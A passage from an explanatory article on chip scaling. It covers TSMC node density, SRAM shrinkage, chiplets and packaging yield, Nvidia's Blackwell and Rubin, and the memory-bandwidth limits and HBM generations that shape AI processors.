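| N5 | 2020 | 1.8 times N7 (logic) |
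| N3 | 2022 | about 1.7 times N5 (logic) |
| N2 | late 2025 | about 1.15 times N3E (mixed chip) |
| A16 | 2027 | 1.07 to 1.10 times N2P (mixed chip) |
| A14 | 2028 | 1.23 times N2 (logic), 1.2 times (mixed chip) |
| A13 | 2029 | 1.06 times A14 (logic) |

From N7 in 2018 to N3 in 2022, TSMC's claimed logic density tripled, doubling every two and a half years. TSMC (2025) promised that A14, arriving two and a half to three years after N2, would be just over 20 percent denser. At that rate, density would take eight to ten years to double. All these figures come from the manufacturer and describe favourable cases, so real chips usually gain less. But TSMC has no reason to understate the gains of its newer nodes, and the slowdown is too large to be explained by a change in how it measures density.

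TSMC (2026) describes A13 as a direct shrink of A14 that saves 6 percent of the area. Every length falls to 97 percent of its former value, and 0.97² is 0.94. Much of A13's appeal is that customers can move an A14 design to it with little extra work. TSMC now plans a new node every year for phones and other consumer devices, where a small improvement is acceptable if it is easy to adopt, and one every two years for AI and other high-performance chips. A12, which succeeds A16 in the high-performance line, is also due in 2029, but TSMC has not published a density for it.

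Bringing a new generation into production has not become any faster. Wei said in July 2026 that it now takes five to seven years to develop a generation such as A14, build the factories and reach large-scale production (TechNews, *魏哲家曝先進製程進度！A14 於 2028 年量產，A13 與 A12 接棒 2029 年登場*, 2026). A14 was on schedule that month, with trial production due in 2027 and volume production in 2028 (Chen, *TSMC says A14 process on track for 2028 volume production*, 2026).

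The other two leading manufacturers, Intel and Samsung, also report gains in density. Intel's 18A node, which it uses for its Panther Lake laptop processors, already combines nanosheets with backside power. Intel claims up to 30 percent more density than its previous node, Intel 3, and has promised about another 30 percent for 14A. Samsung said that its 2-nanometre node, SF2, would reduce area by only about 5 percent compared with its 3-nanometre node. Samsung has struggled with yield, which Chang and Chao, citing outside reports, put in the mid-50-percent range for 2-nanometre chips in May 2026.

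### Why memory cells shrink less

Static random-access memory, or SRAM, sits on the same die as a processor's logic and holds the data the processor is about to use. A standard SRAM cell stores one bit in six transistors. Four form two circuits that keep each other in opposite states, one at 0 and the other at 1. The remaining two connect the cell to the rest of the chip when the processor reads or writes it.

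These memory cells have benefited less from the techniques that made logic denser. Designers shortened logic blocks by cutting the number of fins per transistor from three to two or one, but the densest memory cells already used one. Their layout was already about as tight as the manufacturing rules allowed, because a chip repeats the same cell many millions of times and small savings in area add up. Random variation between transistors also does more harm in memory cells. A cell can lose its bit during a read if its transistors don't match closely enough, and a chip has so many cells that even very rare mismatches will occur.

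TSMC's published cell sizes show the result. The last column is one bit divided by the area of its cell.

| Node | Area of densest SRAM cell | Megabits per square millimetre |
|---|---|---|
| N5 | 0.021 square micrometres | 48 |
| N3 (first version) | 0.0199 | 50 |
| N3E (the main version) | 0.021 | 48 |
| N2 | 0.0175 | 57 |

A working memory also needs circuits to select and read the cells, which lowers N2's actual density to about 38 megabits per square millimetre. The cell became 1.2 times as dense over the five years from N5 to N2, with no improvement between N5 and N3E. TSMC put the increase in logic density between N5 and N3E at 1.6 times.

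A new node therefore increases a chip's density less when much of the chip is memory. If a chip that is half logic and half SRAM by area moves from N5 to N3E, the logic shrinks from 50 to 31 percent of the original area while the memory stays at 50 percent. The whole chip becomes only 1.23 times as dense, and memory now fills 62 percent of it. On the 2014 panel, Aitken recalled that the industry's 2000 roadmap had projected that memory would take up 94 percent of a chip by 2014. That did not happen, partly because designers found so many uses for extra logic.

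N2's nanosheets allowed memory cells to shrink somewhat again, and A14 may do the same. If A14 made only the logic denser, by 1.23 times, TSMC's mixed chip would become about 1.10 times as dense. TSMC's published figure of 1.2 for the whole chip implies that the memory and analogue half also becomes about 17 percent denser, although rounding makes this a loose estimate.

### Stacked transistors and two-dimensional materials

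The most developed proposal for what comes after nanosheets is the complementary field-effect transistor, or CFET. Nearly all digital circuits pair an n-type transistor, which conducts when its gate voltage is high, with a p-type transistor, which conducts when it is low. The two currently sit side by side with a gap between them, but a CFET stacks one on top of the other. In the ideal case this would halve the area, but the lower transistor still needs contacts that reach past the upper one.

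TSMC has built CFET memory cells with a footprint about 30 percent smaller than comparable nanosheet cells, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Unleashing the intelligence revolution* (2026). That would make them about 1.4 times as dense, a larger gain than SRAM made from N5 to N2. The company has also shown CFET ring oscillators, which are loops of simple switching circuits used to measure speed. These show that CFETs' stacked transistors can work together as a circuit, but a processor is much harder to make because billions of them have to work at an acceptable yield. TSMC's published roadmap to 2029 does not include a CFET node.

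Two-dimensional materials are at an earlier stage. A shorter channel must also be thinner for the gate to control it, but in silicon only a few nanometres thick, electrons scatter off the rough surfaces and slow down. A sheet of molybdenum disulphide is three atoms thick and has naturally smooth faces, so it could in theory carry current well at a thickness where silicon can't. Nenni (2026), in *Dr. Y.J. Mii on TSMC Technology Leadership in 2026*, reports that the performance of TSMC's experimental transistors has improved significantly, but still describes the work as research. The largest circuits made from these materials are small and slow compared with silicon ones. In 2025 a group at Fudan University in Shanghai built a simple 32-bit processor from 5,900 molybdenum disulphide transistors, about 2.6 times as many as Intel's first microprocessor had in 1971.

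## Chiplets: one processor from several dies

TSMC's A14 node will make a mixed chip only 1.2 times as dense as N2 does, so doubling the transistors will take about 1.7 times the silicon. Lithography machines limit how large a single die can be, and a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. Chipmakers get around both problems by dividing a processor into chiplets, which are dies designed to work together in one package. AMD, which designs processors for PCs and servers, describes chiplets as simpler building blocks that it can mix and match and that usually cost less to make.

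Packages with several dies are much older than the word "chiplet". IBM's mainframes of the early 1980s had about 100 chips in one water-cooled module, and Intel's Pentium Pro of 1995 had a processor and a separate cache memory side by side in one package. In most of these multi-chip modules, the package mainly saved space and shortened the wires between chips. A chiplet depends more on its neighbours. The processor cores in AMD's 2019 server chips, for example, can reach memory only through another die. The two terms overlap, and AMD calls the 2019 design a multi-chip module.

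Signals between separate chips on a circuit board have to leave one package, cross several centimetres of board and enter another. Chiplets sit a few millimetres apart or less in the same package, so the wires between them can be shorter, finer and more numerous.

### The largest die a machine can print

A lithography machine prints one small field of the wafer at a time, using a mask, or reticle, whose pattern is four times as large in each direction as the printed image. The largest field measures 26 by 33 millimetres, and its area, 858 square millimetres, is called the reticle limit. Nvidia's H100 is a single die of 814 square millimetres, or 95 percent of the limit.

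Larger dies were one of the two sources of growth that Moore still counted on in 1975. The biggest processors have now reached the limit set by the field, the area a lithography machine can print in one exposure, and the next machines will have a smaller field. The wider cone of light in High-NA EUV machines would hit the mask at such steep angles that its raised pattern would cast shadows. To avoid this, the optics shrink the pattern eightfold in one direction and fourfold in the other. The mask stays the same size, so the field halves to 26 by 16.5 millimetres, or 429 square millimetres. To print a larger die, a manufacturer has to join two exposures precisely in every layer made on such a machine.

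### Why small dies waste less silicon

Suppose defects land on a wafer at random and independently, and any defect ruins the die it hits. If there are D defects per square centimetre, a die with an area of A square centimetres has AD defects on average. The Poisson distribution then gives the probability that it has none, which is the yield:

Y = exp(−AD).

With D = 0.1, an 800-square-millimetre die has 0.8 defects on average and a yield of exp(−0.8), or 45 percent. A 200-square-millimetre die has 0.2 defects on average and a yield of 82 percent. The silicon area needed for each working processor is the total area of its dies divided by their yield.

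| Design | Area of each die | Yield | Silicon per working processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One die | 800 mm² | 45% | 1,780 mm² |
| Four dies, no area for links | 200 mm² | 82% | 977 mm² |
| Four dies, 10% extra area for links | 220 mm² | 80% | 1,097 mm² |
| Sixteen dies, 10% extra area for links | 55 mm² | 95% | 930 mm² |

Four dies need 38 percent less silicon than one, even with 10 percent extra area for the circuits that connect them. Going from four dies to 16 saves much less, and the real saving would be even smaller because more dies need more links.

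Splitting the processor saves silicon because the manufacturer can test each die before assembly, so a defect wastes only a quarter of the silicon. Without that test, the chance of a working processor would be unchanged, because four 200-square-millimetre dies would all work with a probability of 0.82 to the fourth power, which is the same 45 percent. *Enabling the Transition to Heterogeneous Integration* (Black, 2021), a talk by an AMD engineer, points out that testing can be difficult because an unpackaged chiplet may have few contacts to test it through, a limited power supply and only part of the circuitry it needs to run.

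With four dies and 10 percent extra area, splitting saves silicon only if the original die is larger than about 130 square millimetres, because on smaller dies the links take more silicon than the better yield saves. The more expensive package raises the threshold further. The formula tends to overstate the losses of large dies, because real defects cluster, which leaves more dies untouched, and some defects do little harm. The full H100 design has 144 groups of cores, but Nvidia sells it with 132 active, so many dies with a faulty group can still be sold.

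### AMD's four-die server processor

AMD's first EPYC server processor, released in 2017, had 32 cores on four identical 213-square-millimetre dies made at a 14-nanometre node. *Pioneering Chiplet Technology and Design*, an AMD paper by Naffziger, Beck and colleagues (2021), compares it with a hypothetical 32-core processor on one die of 777 square millimetres. According to the result quoted by The Next Platform, the four dies had a total area of 852 square millimetres, about 10 percent more, but the processor cost only 0.59 times as much as the single-die version would have.

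The Poisson formula comes close to this figure. The ratio of silicon costs is

(852 ÷ 777) × exp(−(7.77 − 2.13) × D),

which is 0.62 for D = 0.1 and 0.59 for D = 0.11. AMD used its own yield model and historical defect data for a mature process, so the agreement suggests that its estimate is reasonable. It isn't a measurement, since AMD never made the large die. The large die would have fitted within the reticle limit, and AMD rejected it because of its cost.

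The second generation, in 2019, divided the processor by function. AMD made the cores at a 7-nanometre node and moved the memory controllers and external connections, which gain little from a newer, more expensive node, to a central die at 14 nanometres. It also used the core die in desktop processors, so it needed only three die designs for its whole second-generation server line and most of its desktop processors of the time. To make a cheaper server model, it left out some of the core dies. Black adds that chiplets allowed more cores than AMD could have fitted on one die.

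### How the dies are joined

The cheapest way to connect dies is through the organic substrate, the layered board of resin and copper that forms the base of most processor packages. AMD did this in the first two EPYC generations. The dies sit face down on solder bumps, typically about 130 micrometres apart, which leaves room for about 60 connections per square millimetre. With so few wires, each has to carry data very fast, and the circuits that send and receive these signals use area and power.

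An interposer, originally a thin slice of silicon that carries wires but usually no transistors, provides finer wiring. Its bumps can be about 45 micrometres apart, or roughly 490 per square millimetre. TSMC's version is called CoWoS, short for chip on wafer on substrate. TSMC makes the interposers on a wafer, attaches the dies, cuts the wafer into separate assemblies and mounts each on an organic substrate. Vertical copper connections called through-silicon vias carry power and external signals through the interposer.

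Many slow wires can then carry as much data as a few fast ones. Black describes AMD's 2015 graphics processor Fiji, which had a 596-square-millimetre processor die and four stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on an interposer. The connection between the processor and the memory was 4,096 bits wide and carried 512 gigabytes per second, so each data wire had to carry only one gigabit per second.

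Intel's EMIB (embedded multi-die interconnect bridge) uses much less silicon than a full interposer. Intel buries a small silicon bridge in the organic substrate under the facing edges of two dies. Signals between the dies travel through the bridge's fine wires, and everything else goes through the substrate. A newer version, EMIB-T, adds vertical connections through the bridge. TSMC's CoWoS-L similarly replaces the full silicon interposer with small bridges set in a layer of moulded resin.

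For chiplets from different companies to work together, the companies also have to agree on how the dies exchange data. Intel, AMD, TSMC and others published Universal Chiplet Interconnect Express (UCIe) in 2022 for this purpose. The standard covers the positions of the bumps, the electrical signals and the protocols that run over them. Its first version set these targets, with bandwidth counted in both directions:

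| Type of package | Distance between bumps | Maximum bandwidth per millimetre of die edge | Energy per bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organic substrate | 100–130 micrometres | 224 GB/s | 0.5 picojoules |
| Interposer or bridge | 25–55 micrometres | 1,317 GB/s | 0.25 picojoules |

These are targets for a well-designed link, and early products used more energy. According to AMD, the links between the dies of its first EPYC used about 2 picojoules per bit, and the links between two processors on a board used about 11. A wire within a die needs roughly 0.1 picojoules per bit for each millimetre. At the speeds of AI processors, the difference can be hundreds of watts. A link that carries 10 terabytes (80 trillion bits) per second would use 20 watts at 0.25 picojoules per bit, 160 watts at 2 and 880 watts at 11.

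Even a good link between dies adds delay compared with wires on one die. UCIe allows up to two nanoseconds to send and receive a signal, or eight clock cycles for a processor running at 4 GHz. In the first EPYC, a core took longer to fetch data from memory attached to another die than from memory attached to its own. The central die of the second generation made these delays more even. The number of wires that can leave a die is also limited, because bumps are hundreds of times farther apart than the finest wires inside it. Designers therefore try to divide a processor where relatively little data has to cross between dies.

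AMD (2024) concedes that a finished package can have a lower overall yield than its individual chiplets. If attaching each part succeeds 99 percent of the time, a package with ten parts works about 90 percent of the time, and each failure may waste ten good parts. Black also warns that doubling a processor's capability by adding a second die takes more than twice the silicon, since some of the area goes to interfaces and duplicated circuits. Chiplets are thus a weaker substitute for higher density, which used to provide the extra transistors in the same area.

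### Blackwell and Rubin

Nvidia used chiplets to make a processor larger than one die could be. Its Blackwell processor, released in 2024, and its successor Rubin each consist of two dies close to the reticle limit. Dies of about 800 square millimetres don't have the better yield of small dies, so AMD's cost comparison doesn't apply to these processors.

The NVIDIA High-Bandwidth Interface (NV-HBI) connects the two dies. Nvidia gives its speed in Blackwell as 10 terabytes per second. If the shared edge is 26 to 33 millimetres long, it carries 300 to 385 gigabytes per second per millimetre, which is more than the UCIe target for an organic substrate but well within the range for an interposer or bridge.

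This speed is high enough for software to treat the pair as one GPU. Blackwell's memory supplies about 8 terabytes per second, and half of the memory is attached to each die. If both dies read evenly from all the memory, half the data, or about 4 terabytes per second, has to cross between them. A connection outside the package could hardly carry that much. In Nvidia's July 2026 description of Rubin, the link from each GPU to the others in its rack carries 3.6 terabytes per second, and the standard connection to a host computer carries only 0.256.

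| Processor | Year | Dies | Transistors | Transistors per die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 2022 | 1 | 80 billion | 80 billion |
| Blackwell | 2024 | 2 | 208 billion | 104 billion |
| Rubin | 2026 | 2 | 336 billion | 168 billion |

Rubin has 4.2 times as many transistors as the H100 had four years earlier, slightly more than two doublings. One doubling came from adding a second die, and the other came from denser circuits, with a small contribution from changes in die area. Most of the second doubling came with the move from Blackwell to Rubin, which TSMC makes at its N3P node. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Rubin GPU Packs 336 Billion Transistors* puts the increase in transistors between those two at about 62 percent. Going from one die to two also doubles the area of expensive silicon in each processor, and Nvidia would have to add two more dies to repeat the step.

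Two-die processors have also made it less clear what counts as one GPU. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Rubin GPUs in 2026, Rubin Ultra in 2027* (2025) quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that "Blackwell was named wrong". Nvidia planned to count dies from Rubin onwards, which would have made a rack of 72 processors an "NVL144" although, as Lockwood notes, the hardware count had not changed. By 2026 it was counting packages again. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* (2026) describes the same rack as an NVL72 with 72 Rubin GPUs. Comparisons based on the number of GPUs can therefore be off by a factor of two.

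### Packages larger than a die

An interposer can be larger than the reticle limit because its wires are coarse enough for a manufacturer to stitch several exposures together. In 2021, Black thought that the stitched interposers of the time left little room to grow. TSMC has since gone well beyond them, and it measures its packages in reticles, or multiples of 858 square millimetres. TSMC and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap* give the following plan:

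| Year of production | Size in reticles | Area | Memory stacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5.5 | 4,719 mm² | up to 12 |
| 2027 | 9.5 | 8,151 mm² | 12 |
| 2028 | 14 | 12,012 mm² | 20 |
| 2029 | more than 14 | more than 12,012 mm² | 24 |
| 2029 (SoW-X) | 40 | 34,320 mm² | not given |

The 14-reticle package will have room for about ten large compute dies. SoW-X, or System-on-Wafer, is a separate technology for building wafer-scale packages. Its 40 reticles equal almost half the area of a 300-millimetre wafer.

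A TSMC vice president said in May 2026 that yield at 5.5 reticles had passed 98 percent, according to Chang and Chao. They also cite reports of about 90 percent for Intel's EMIB-T. If a failed package is a total loss, a 98 percent yield adds about 2 percent to the cost of each working package, and a 90 percent yield adds 11 percent. But TSMC has not said which products its figure covers or whether it includes parts that fail later tests.

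If the 5.5-reticle package holds four compute dies and 12 memory stacks, a 98 percent yield means that each of the 16 parts attaches successfully about 99.87 percent of the time. At the same rate, a 14-reticle package with ten compute dies and 20 memory stacks would yield about 96 percent. This estimate is optimistic because it treats each attachment as independent, whereas a package that bends can spoil many connections at once.

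TSMC also expects the largest packages of 2029 to hold 48 times as many compute transistors as a high-end package of 2024. Most of the increase would come from using 24 dies instead of two, and the rest from a fourfold gain in density between N7 and A14. Tom's Hardware notes that this comparison overstates the gain, because leading processors of 2024 didn't use N7. Blackwell used a node from the N5 family, with logic about 1.8 times as dense, which reduces the increase to about 27-fold. TSMC's figure also depends on customers stacking compute dies in pairs. If heat prevents that and the lower die holds only memory, the increase falls further, to about 13-fold. That is still more than the 5.7-fold growth from doubling every two years for five years, but Tom's Hardware expects such a package to cost around ten times as much as a high-end one from the mid-2020s.

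The shape of the wafer also becomes a problem. A square interposer of 14 reticles is about 110 millimetres on a side, and only three fit on a round 300-millimetre wafer. TSMC is developing a process called CoPoS that uses rectangular panels instead, and a panel of 515 by 510 millimetres could hold 16 of these interposers. Panels are unlikely to replace wafers soon. TSMC says its wafer-based CoWoS process can grow to 58 large dies in one package, according to *TSMC says panel packaging won't replace CoWoS anytime soon* (Shilov, 2026).

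### The four-die Rubin Ultra

Nvidia's next planned package was Rubin Ultra, announced in March 2025 for the second half of 2027 with four reticle-sized GPU dies and one terabyte of memory, as DatacenterDynamics reported at the time. Nvidia presented the same plan a year later at GTC, its annual conference, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs* (2026). heise online's *Kyber Rack* (2026) lists 800 square millimetres for each die and 16 memory stacks. The package was to perform 100 quadrillion four-bit operations per second, twice as many as Rubin. Nvidia showed boards for it with the processor slots covered, and heise online presumed that no finished samples existed.

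On 30 June 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote on X that Nvidia had cancelled this version and that the new Rubin Ultra would be half the size and have half the performance. *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design* (Shilov, 2026) covered the claim the same day and gave manufacturing concerns as the reported reason. Another analyst, Global Semi Research, gave a more specific explanation, cited in *曝英伟达4芯片Rubin Ultra“发布仅三个月后就遭取消”引热议* (龙, 2026). With four dies in two rows of two on CoWoS-L, the substrate reportedly bent in several directions, so the dies could not make full contact with it.

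The explanation is physically plausible. Silicon expands by about 3 parts per million for each degree of warming, and an organic substrate by about 15. After soldering, the package cools by roughly 200 degrees. Over a width of 100 millimetres, the silicon would shrink by 0.06 millimetres and the substrate by 0.3 if each were free to move. Because they are attached, the mismatch bends the package. The solder joints under the dies are only a few hundredths of a millimetre high, which leaves little room for bending. For the same materials and thickness, the height of the bend grows with the square of the width, and so in proportion to the area. A package of 14 reticles would bend about two and a half times as much as one of 5.5 unless TSMC made it stiffer or matched the materials better.

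Nvidia has confirmed neither the cancellation nor the warping. Li (2026), in *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline*, reports that the company denied Kyber, the rack designed for Rubin Ultra, would slip to 2028 and said its roadmap was unchanged. A few days later Nvidia said "our roadmap is intact" and Huang promised "giant amounts" of Rubin-based machines, but Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*, notes that Huang did not address the rumoured rack delay. These statements leave open how many dies a package will contain. Nvidia could release a two-die Rubin Ultra in 2027 and still say it had kept to its roadmap.

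Some of SemiAnalysis's critics on X called the report old news from March, which would not make it false. Another called it misleading because the total number of dies had not changed. Both could be right if Nvidia puts the same four dies into two packages. The rack would then keep most of its peak computing speed, but data moving between the two pairs of dies would have to travel between packages over a slower link that uses more energy per bit. In September, *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise* (Wang, 2026) reported a further change, to memory stacks of eight dies instead of 12. Nvidia has not confirmed that report either, and it attributes the change to memory prices rather than packaging problems.

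Nvidia more likely than not cancelled its four-die plan, since the claim is specific and the company has had months to repeat the plan but has not. The cause is less certain because the explanation comes from a single analyst firm. If warping was the cause, TSMC has to solve it before 2028 to put ten large compute dies in one package. Panels are unlikely to help in time, because TSMC plans to start using them in volume production between late 2028 and mid-2029.

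## Stacked memory and the supply of data

A processor can only calculate with data that has reached it, so the memory beside the dies matters as much as the dies. For decades, arithmetic speed has grown much faster than the rate at which memory delivers data. William Wulf and Sally McKee of the University of Virginia named this gap the memory wall in 1995. They were concerned with latency, the delay before requested data arrives. AI processors can usually request data well in advance, so their main constraint is bandwidth, the amount of data that arrives each second.

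Amir Gholami and colleagues at Berkeley estimated in 2024 that for two decades the peak speed of server processors had tripled every two years, while memory bandwidth had grown 1.6-fold. Over 20 years, speed grew about 59,000-fold and bandwidth about 110-fold at those rates. Adding transistors directly increases the arithmetic a chip can do, but data has to enter the die through external connections, and the number of these has grown much more slowly.

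Memory on the processor die avoids these connections but holds too little data. At the N2 node's 38 megabits per square millimetre, an 800-square-millimetre die filled entirely with SRAM would hold 3.8 gigabytes. Large AI models need hundreds of gigabytes, so they are stored in DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), which holds each bit as charge on a tiny capacitor and needs only one transistor per bit. Manufacturers make DRAM with a different process from logic, so it comes on separate dies.

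### The roofline model

Samuel Williams, Andrew Waterman and David Patterson published a simple way to tell which limit applies to a calculation in 2009. In their roofline model,

attainable speed = the smaller of peak speed and (bandwidth × operations per byte).

The last term is the number of operations the processor performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. On a graph, the attainable speed rises with this number and then levels off at the peak, like a sloping roof that meets a flat one. The model assumes that the chip calculates and moves data at the same time without interruption, so real programs run somewhat slower than this limit.

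Nvidia's H100 has a memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second and performs up to 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers (FP16). A calculation that does 100 operations per byte moved to or from memory can run at no more than 335 trillion operations per second, about a third of the peak. Reaching the peak takes 989 ÷ 3.35, or about 295, operations per byte. Memory bandwidth limits calculations that do fewer than this, so only faster memory would speed them up, while the rest are limited by the arithmetic circuits.

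Nvidia lists Rubin's memory bandwidth as 19.2 terabytes per second, less than the 22 it had announced. The table compares the two chips on dense calculations, in which the chip does not skip zeros. The last column converts the threshold from operations per byte to operations per number, using two bytes for an FP16 number, one for FP8 and half a byte for FP4. It ignores the small scale factors that accompany FP4 numbers.

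| Chip and number format | Peak speed (trillion operations per second) | Operations per byte to reach it | Operations per number to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, FP16 | 989 | 295 | 590 |
| Rubin, FP16 | 4,000 | 208 | 417 |
| H100, FP8 | 1,979 | 591 | 591 |
| Rubin, FP8 | 17,500 | 911 | 911 |
| Rubin, FP4 | 35,000 | 1,823 | 911 |

From the H100 to Rubin, bandwidth grew 5.7-fold and FP16 arithmetic only fourfold, so the FP16 threshold fell by about 30 percent. But the lowest-precision training format is FP8 on the H100 and FP4 on Rubin, and between those two the threshold tripled. This overstates the change, because an FP4 number takes only half a byte, so the same bandwidth delivers twice as many numbers as in FP8. Counted per number, the threshold rose about 1.5-fold, the same as when both chips use FP8. The memory wall has therefore become less of a constraint in FP16 and more of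 one in the smaller formats, where Nvidia added most of the extra arithmetic. At 22 terabytes per second, Rubin's thresholds would be 182 operations per byte in FP16 and 1,591 in FP4, which would not change this conclusion.

The small recovery in FP16 also followed a much larger decline. The P100 of 2016, Nvidia's first processor with HBM, needed about 29 operations per byte from memory to reach its FP16 peak. The H100 needed ten times as many, largely because Nvidia had added circuits specialised for matrix multiplication.

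### Why training and text generation meet different limits

A language model consists mostly of large matrices of weights, the numbers it learns in training. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and multiplies each token's list of numbers by these matrices. If a matrix has n rows and n columns and the chip processes B tokens together, the multiplication takes 2Bn² operations. In FP16 the chip has to move 2n² bytes of weights, 2Bn bytes of inputs and 2Bn bytes of results. Dividing the first quantity by the sum of the others gives

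operations per byte = Bn ÷ (n + 2B).

For n = 8,192, processing a single token takes about one operation per byte, while processing 8,192 tokens together takes about 2,700. The workload passes Rubin's FP16 threshold at around 220 tokens.

In training, the whole text is available from the start, so each GPU can process thousands of tokens together and use each weight thousands of times after reading it from memory once. The speed of arithmetic is then usually the limit, though exchanging results between GPUs also takes time. When a model generates text, it cannot start on the next token until it has produced the previous one, so a GPU serving a single conversation processes one token at a time and must read all the weights again for each.

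A model with 70 billion weights in FP8 takes up 70 gigabytes. An H100 can read all the weights 48 times per second, and Rubin can read them 274 times. Each token requires one full read if tokens are generated one by one, so these are also the most tokens per second that each could generate for one user. At two operations per weight, Rubin would perform 38 trillion operations per second, about 0.2 percent of its FP8 peak.

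Serving many users together reduces the reading needed per token, because one reading of the weights produces a token for each user. But each conversation has its own cache of intermediate results for the earlier text, which no other conversation can use. In the part of the model that uses this cache, adding users therefore adds nearly as much reading as arithmetic.

Many recent models are also mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of many blocks of weights. Different users' tokens go to different experts, so those tokens share fewer weights. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, for example, has 128 experts per layer and uses four for each token. If experts were chosen at random, a batch of 32 tokens would activate about 82 of them, and each would process only 1.6 tokens on average.

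Yoon, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware cHBM-Array Accelerator for LLM Decoding*, measured this model on an H100. In the expert layers, the matrix circuits ran at less than 16 percent of capacity until each expert received enough tokens. The ordinary matrix multiplications, which gain most from larger batches, took under 5 percent of generation time with 32 users. Most of the paper's contributors work for SK hynix, which sells HBM and benefits if memory is the bottleneck, but the model's weights are public, so others can repeat the measurement.

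Reading a prompt resembles training, since all its tokens are known in advance. Nvidia designed a separate processor, Rubin CPX, for this stage. It uses 128 gigabytes of GDDR7, a memory made for graphics cards. According to SemiAnalysis' *Another Giant Leap*, GDDR7 costs less than half as much per gigabyte as HBM. Rubin CPX's memory bandwidth is 2 terabytes per second, about a tenth of Rubin's.

### How an HBM stack works

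HBM supplies more bandwidth mainly by using many more wires. An ordinary DDR5 memory module on a circuit board has 64 data lines, and an HBM4 stack has 2,048. Silicon Almanac's *Chips on chips* compares them at 6.4 and 8 gigabits per second per line:

- DDR5 module: 64 × 6.4 ÷ 8 = 51.2 gigabytes per second
- HBM4 stack: 2,048 × 8 ÷ 8 = 2,048 gigabytes per second, or about 2 terabytes

The stack transfers data 40 times as fast because it has 32 times as many data lines and each line is 1.25 times as fast. The wires on a circuit board are too wide and too far apart to fit 2,048 data lines between each stack and the processor, so manufacturers place the stack less than a millimetre from the processor and connect the two through an interposer or silicon bridge.

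Each stack has up to 16 DRAM dies on top of a base die, which contains the circuits that communicate with the processor. The base die needs no memory cells, so a manufacturer can make it with a logic process. Samsung makes its HBM4 base die with a 4-nanometre process, and TSMC offers base dies at its N12 and N3 nodes.

Through-silicon vias carry data up and down the stack. To make one, the manufacturer etches a deep hole into the wafer, coats the hole's wall with an insulator and a barrier that stops copper atoms from spreading into the silicon, and fills the hole with copper. The copper still ends inside the silicon, so the manufacturer attaches the wafer face down to a support and grinds its back until the copper shows. A standard wafer is 775 micrometres thick, while a die in a stack is 30 to 50 micrometres thick. Imec's reference via is 5 micrometres wide and 50 micrometres deep. An HBM2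 die had more than 5,000 vias, since the stack needs connections for power and control signals as well as data.

Microbumps, small copper pillars capped with tin-silver solder, join each die to the next. SK hynix places them about 30 micrometres apart, which allows roughly 1,100 per square millimetre. It then fills the gaps between the dies with a liquid that hardens, while Samsung has used a solid film.

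### From HBM2 to HBM4E

The first HBM, which AMD used in Fiji in 2015, carried 128 gigabytes per second per stack. HBM2 doubled this a year later. For the next three generations, manufacturers kept 1,024 data lines and made each line faster. HBM4 doubled the number of lines, so the HBM4 standard could set a lower speed per line than HBM3E had reached.

| Generation | First used | Data lines | Gigabits per second per line | Terabytes per second per stack | Gigabytes per stack |
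|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2 | 2016 | 1,024 | 2 | 0.26 | up to 8 |
| HBM2E | 2020 | 1,024 | 3.6 | 0.46 | 16 |
| HBM3 | 2022 | 1,024 | 6.4 | 0.82 | up to 24 |
| HBM3E | 2024 | 1,024 | 9.2 | 1.18 | up to 36 |
| HBM4 | 2026 | 2,048 | 8 (standard) | 2.05 | 36 |
| HBM4E | planned for 2027 | 2,048 | 14–16 | 3.6–4.1 | 48 with 12 dies |

The HBM4 standard allows up to 64 gigabytes per stack, with 16 dies of 32 gigabits each, but the usual capacity so far is 36 gigabytes. Bandwidth per stack doubled three times in the ten years from HBM2 to HBM4.

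Bandwidth per processor grew faster than bandwidth per stack because designers also added stacks. The P100 had four stacks, with a total bandwidth of 0.72 terabytes per second. Rubin has eight, with 27 times the total bandwidth. Twice as many stacks and twice as many lines per stack account for a factor of four, and faster lines account for the remaining factor of 6.7. The total bandwidth doubled about every two years, close to the rate of Moore's law, but little of the increase came from smaller transistors alone.

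Adding more stacks is getting harder because each needs a wide interface along the edge of a processor die, which engineers call the shoreline, and a larger interposer does not lengthen that edge. Doubling a die's length and width quadruples its area but only doubles its perimeter. AMD's MI455X has 432 gigabytes of HBM4 and 23.3 terabytes per second of bandwidth, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Nvidia's Rubin ships 13% less memory bandwidth than the launch deck promised* (2026). That capacity corresponds to 12 stacks of 36 gigabytes, which would require each line to carry only about 7.6 gigabits per second.

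Yoon and colleagues propose replacing the central processor with arithmetic circuits in the base dies of 16 HBM stacks, which would have a total memory bandwidth of 44 terabytes per second. They estimate that this design would generate text up to 4.65 times as fast as other advanced designs. Designers can also put the memory directly on top of the processor, where the number of connections can grow with area. Liu, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Efficiency of 3D-Stacked AI Chip Architecture for LLM Inference*, simulated such chips because they could not buy one, and found that extra bandwidth did not always make a model faster. A memory bank can read from only one row at a time, so cores that need different rows of the same bank have to wait. Both designs are expected to provide more bandwidth than HBM beside a GPU, but the gains are still estimates.

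### Flash memory and stacking without further shrinking

In flash memory, which stores data in phones and solid-state drives, stacking has entirely replaced shrinking. A flash cell stores data as trapped charge, which it keeps without power. By about 2015, flat flash cells had shrunk to around 15 nanometres, and two stored values could differ by only a few dozen electrons. Neighbouring cells also disturbed each other.

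Manufacturers went back to larger cells and stacked them vertically. They deposit a tall pile of alternating layers, etch narrow holes through the whole pile, and coat the inside of each hole with a charge-trapping film and a thin silicon channel. A cell forms wherever a hole passes through a conducting layer, so one pattern of holes creates cells on every layer without the manufacturer having to print each layer separately.

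| Year | Company | Layers of cells |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Samsung | 24 |
| 2015 | Samsung | 48 |
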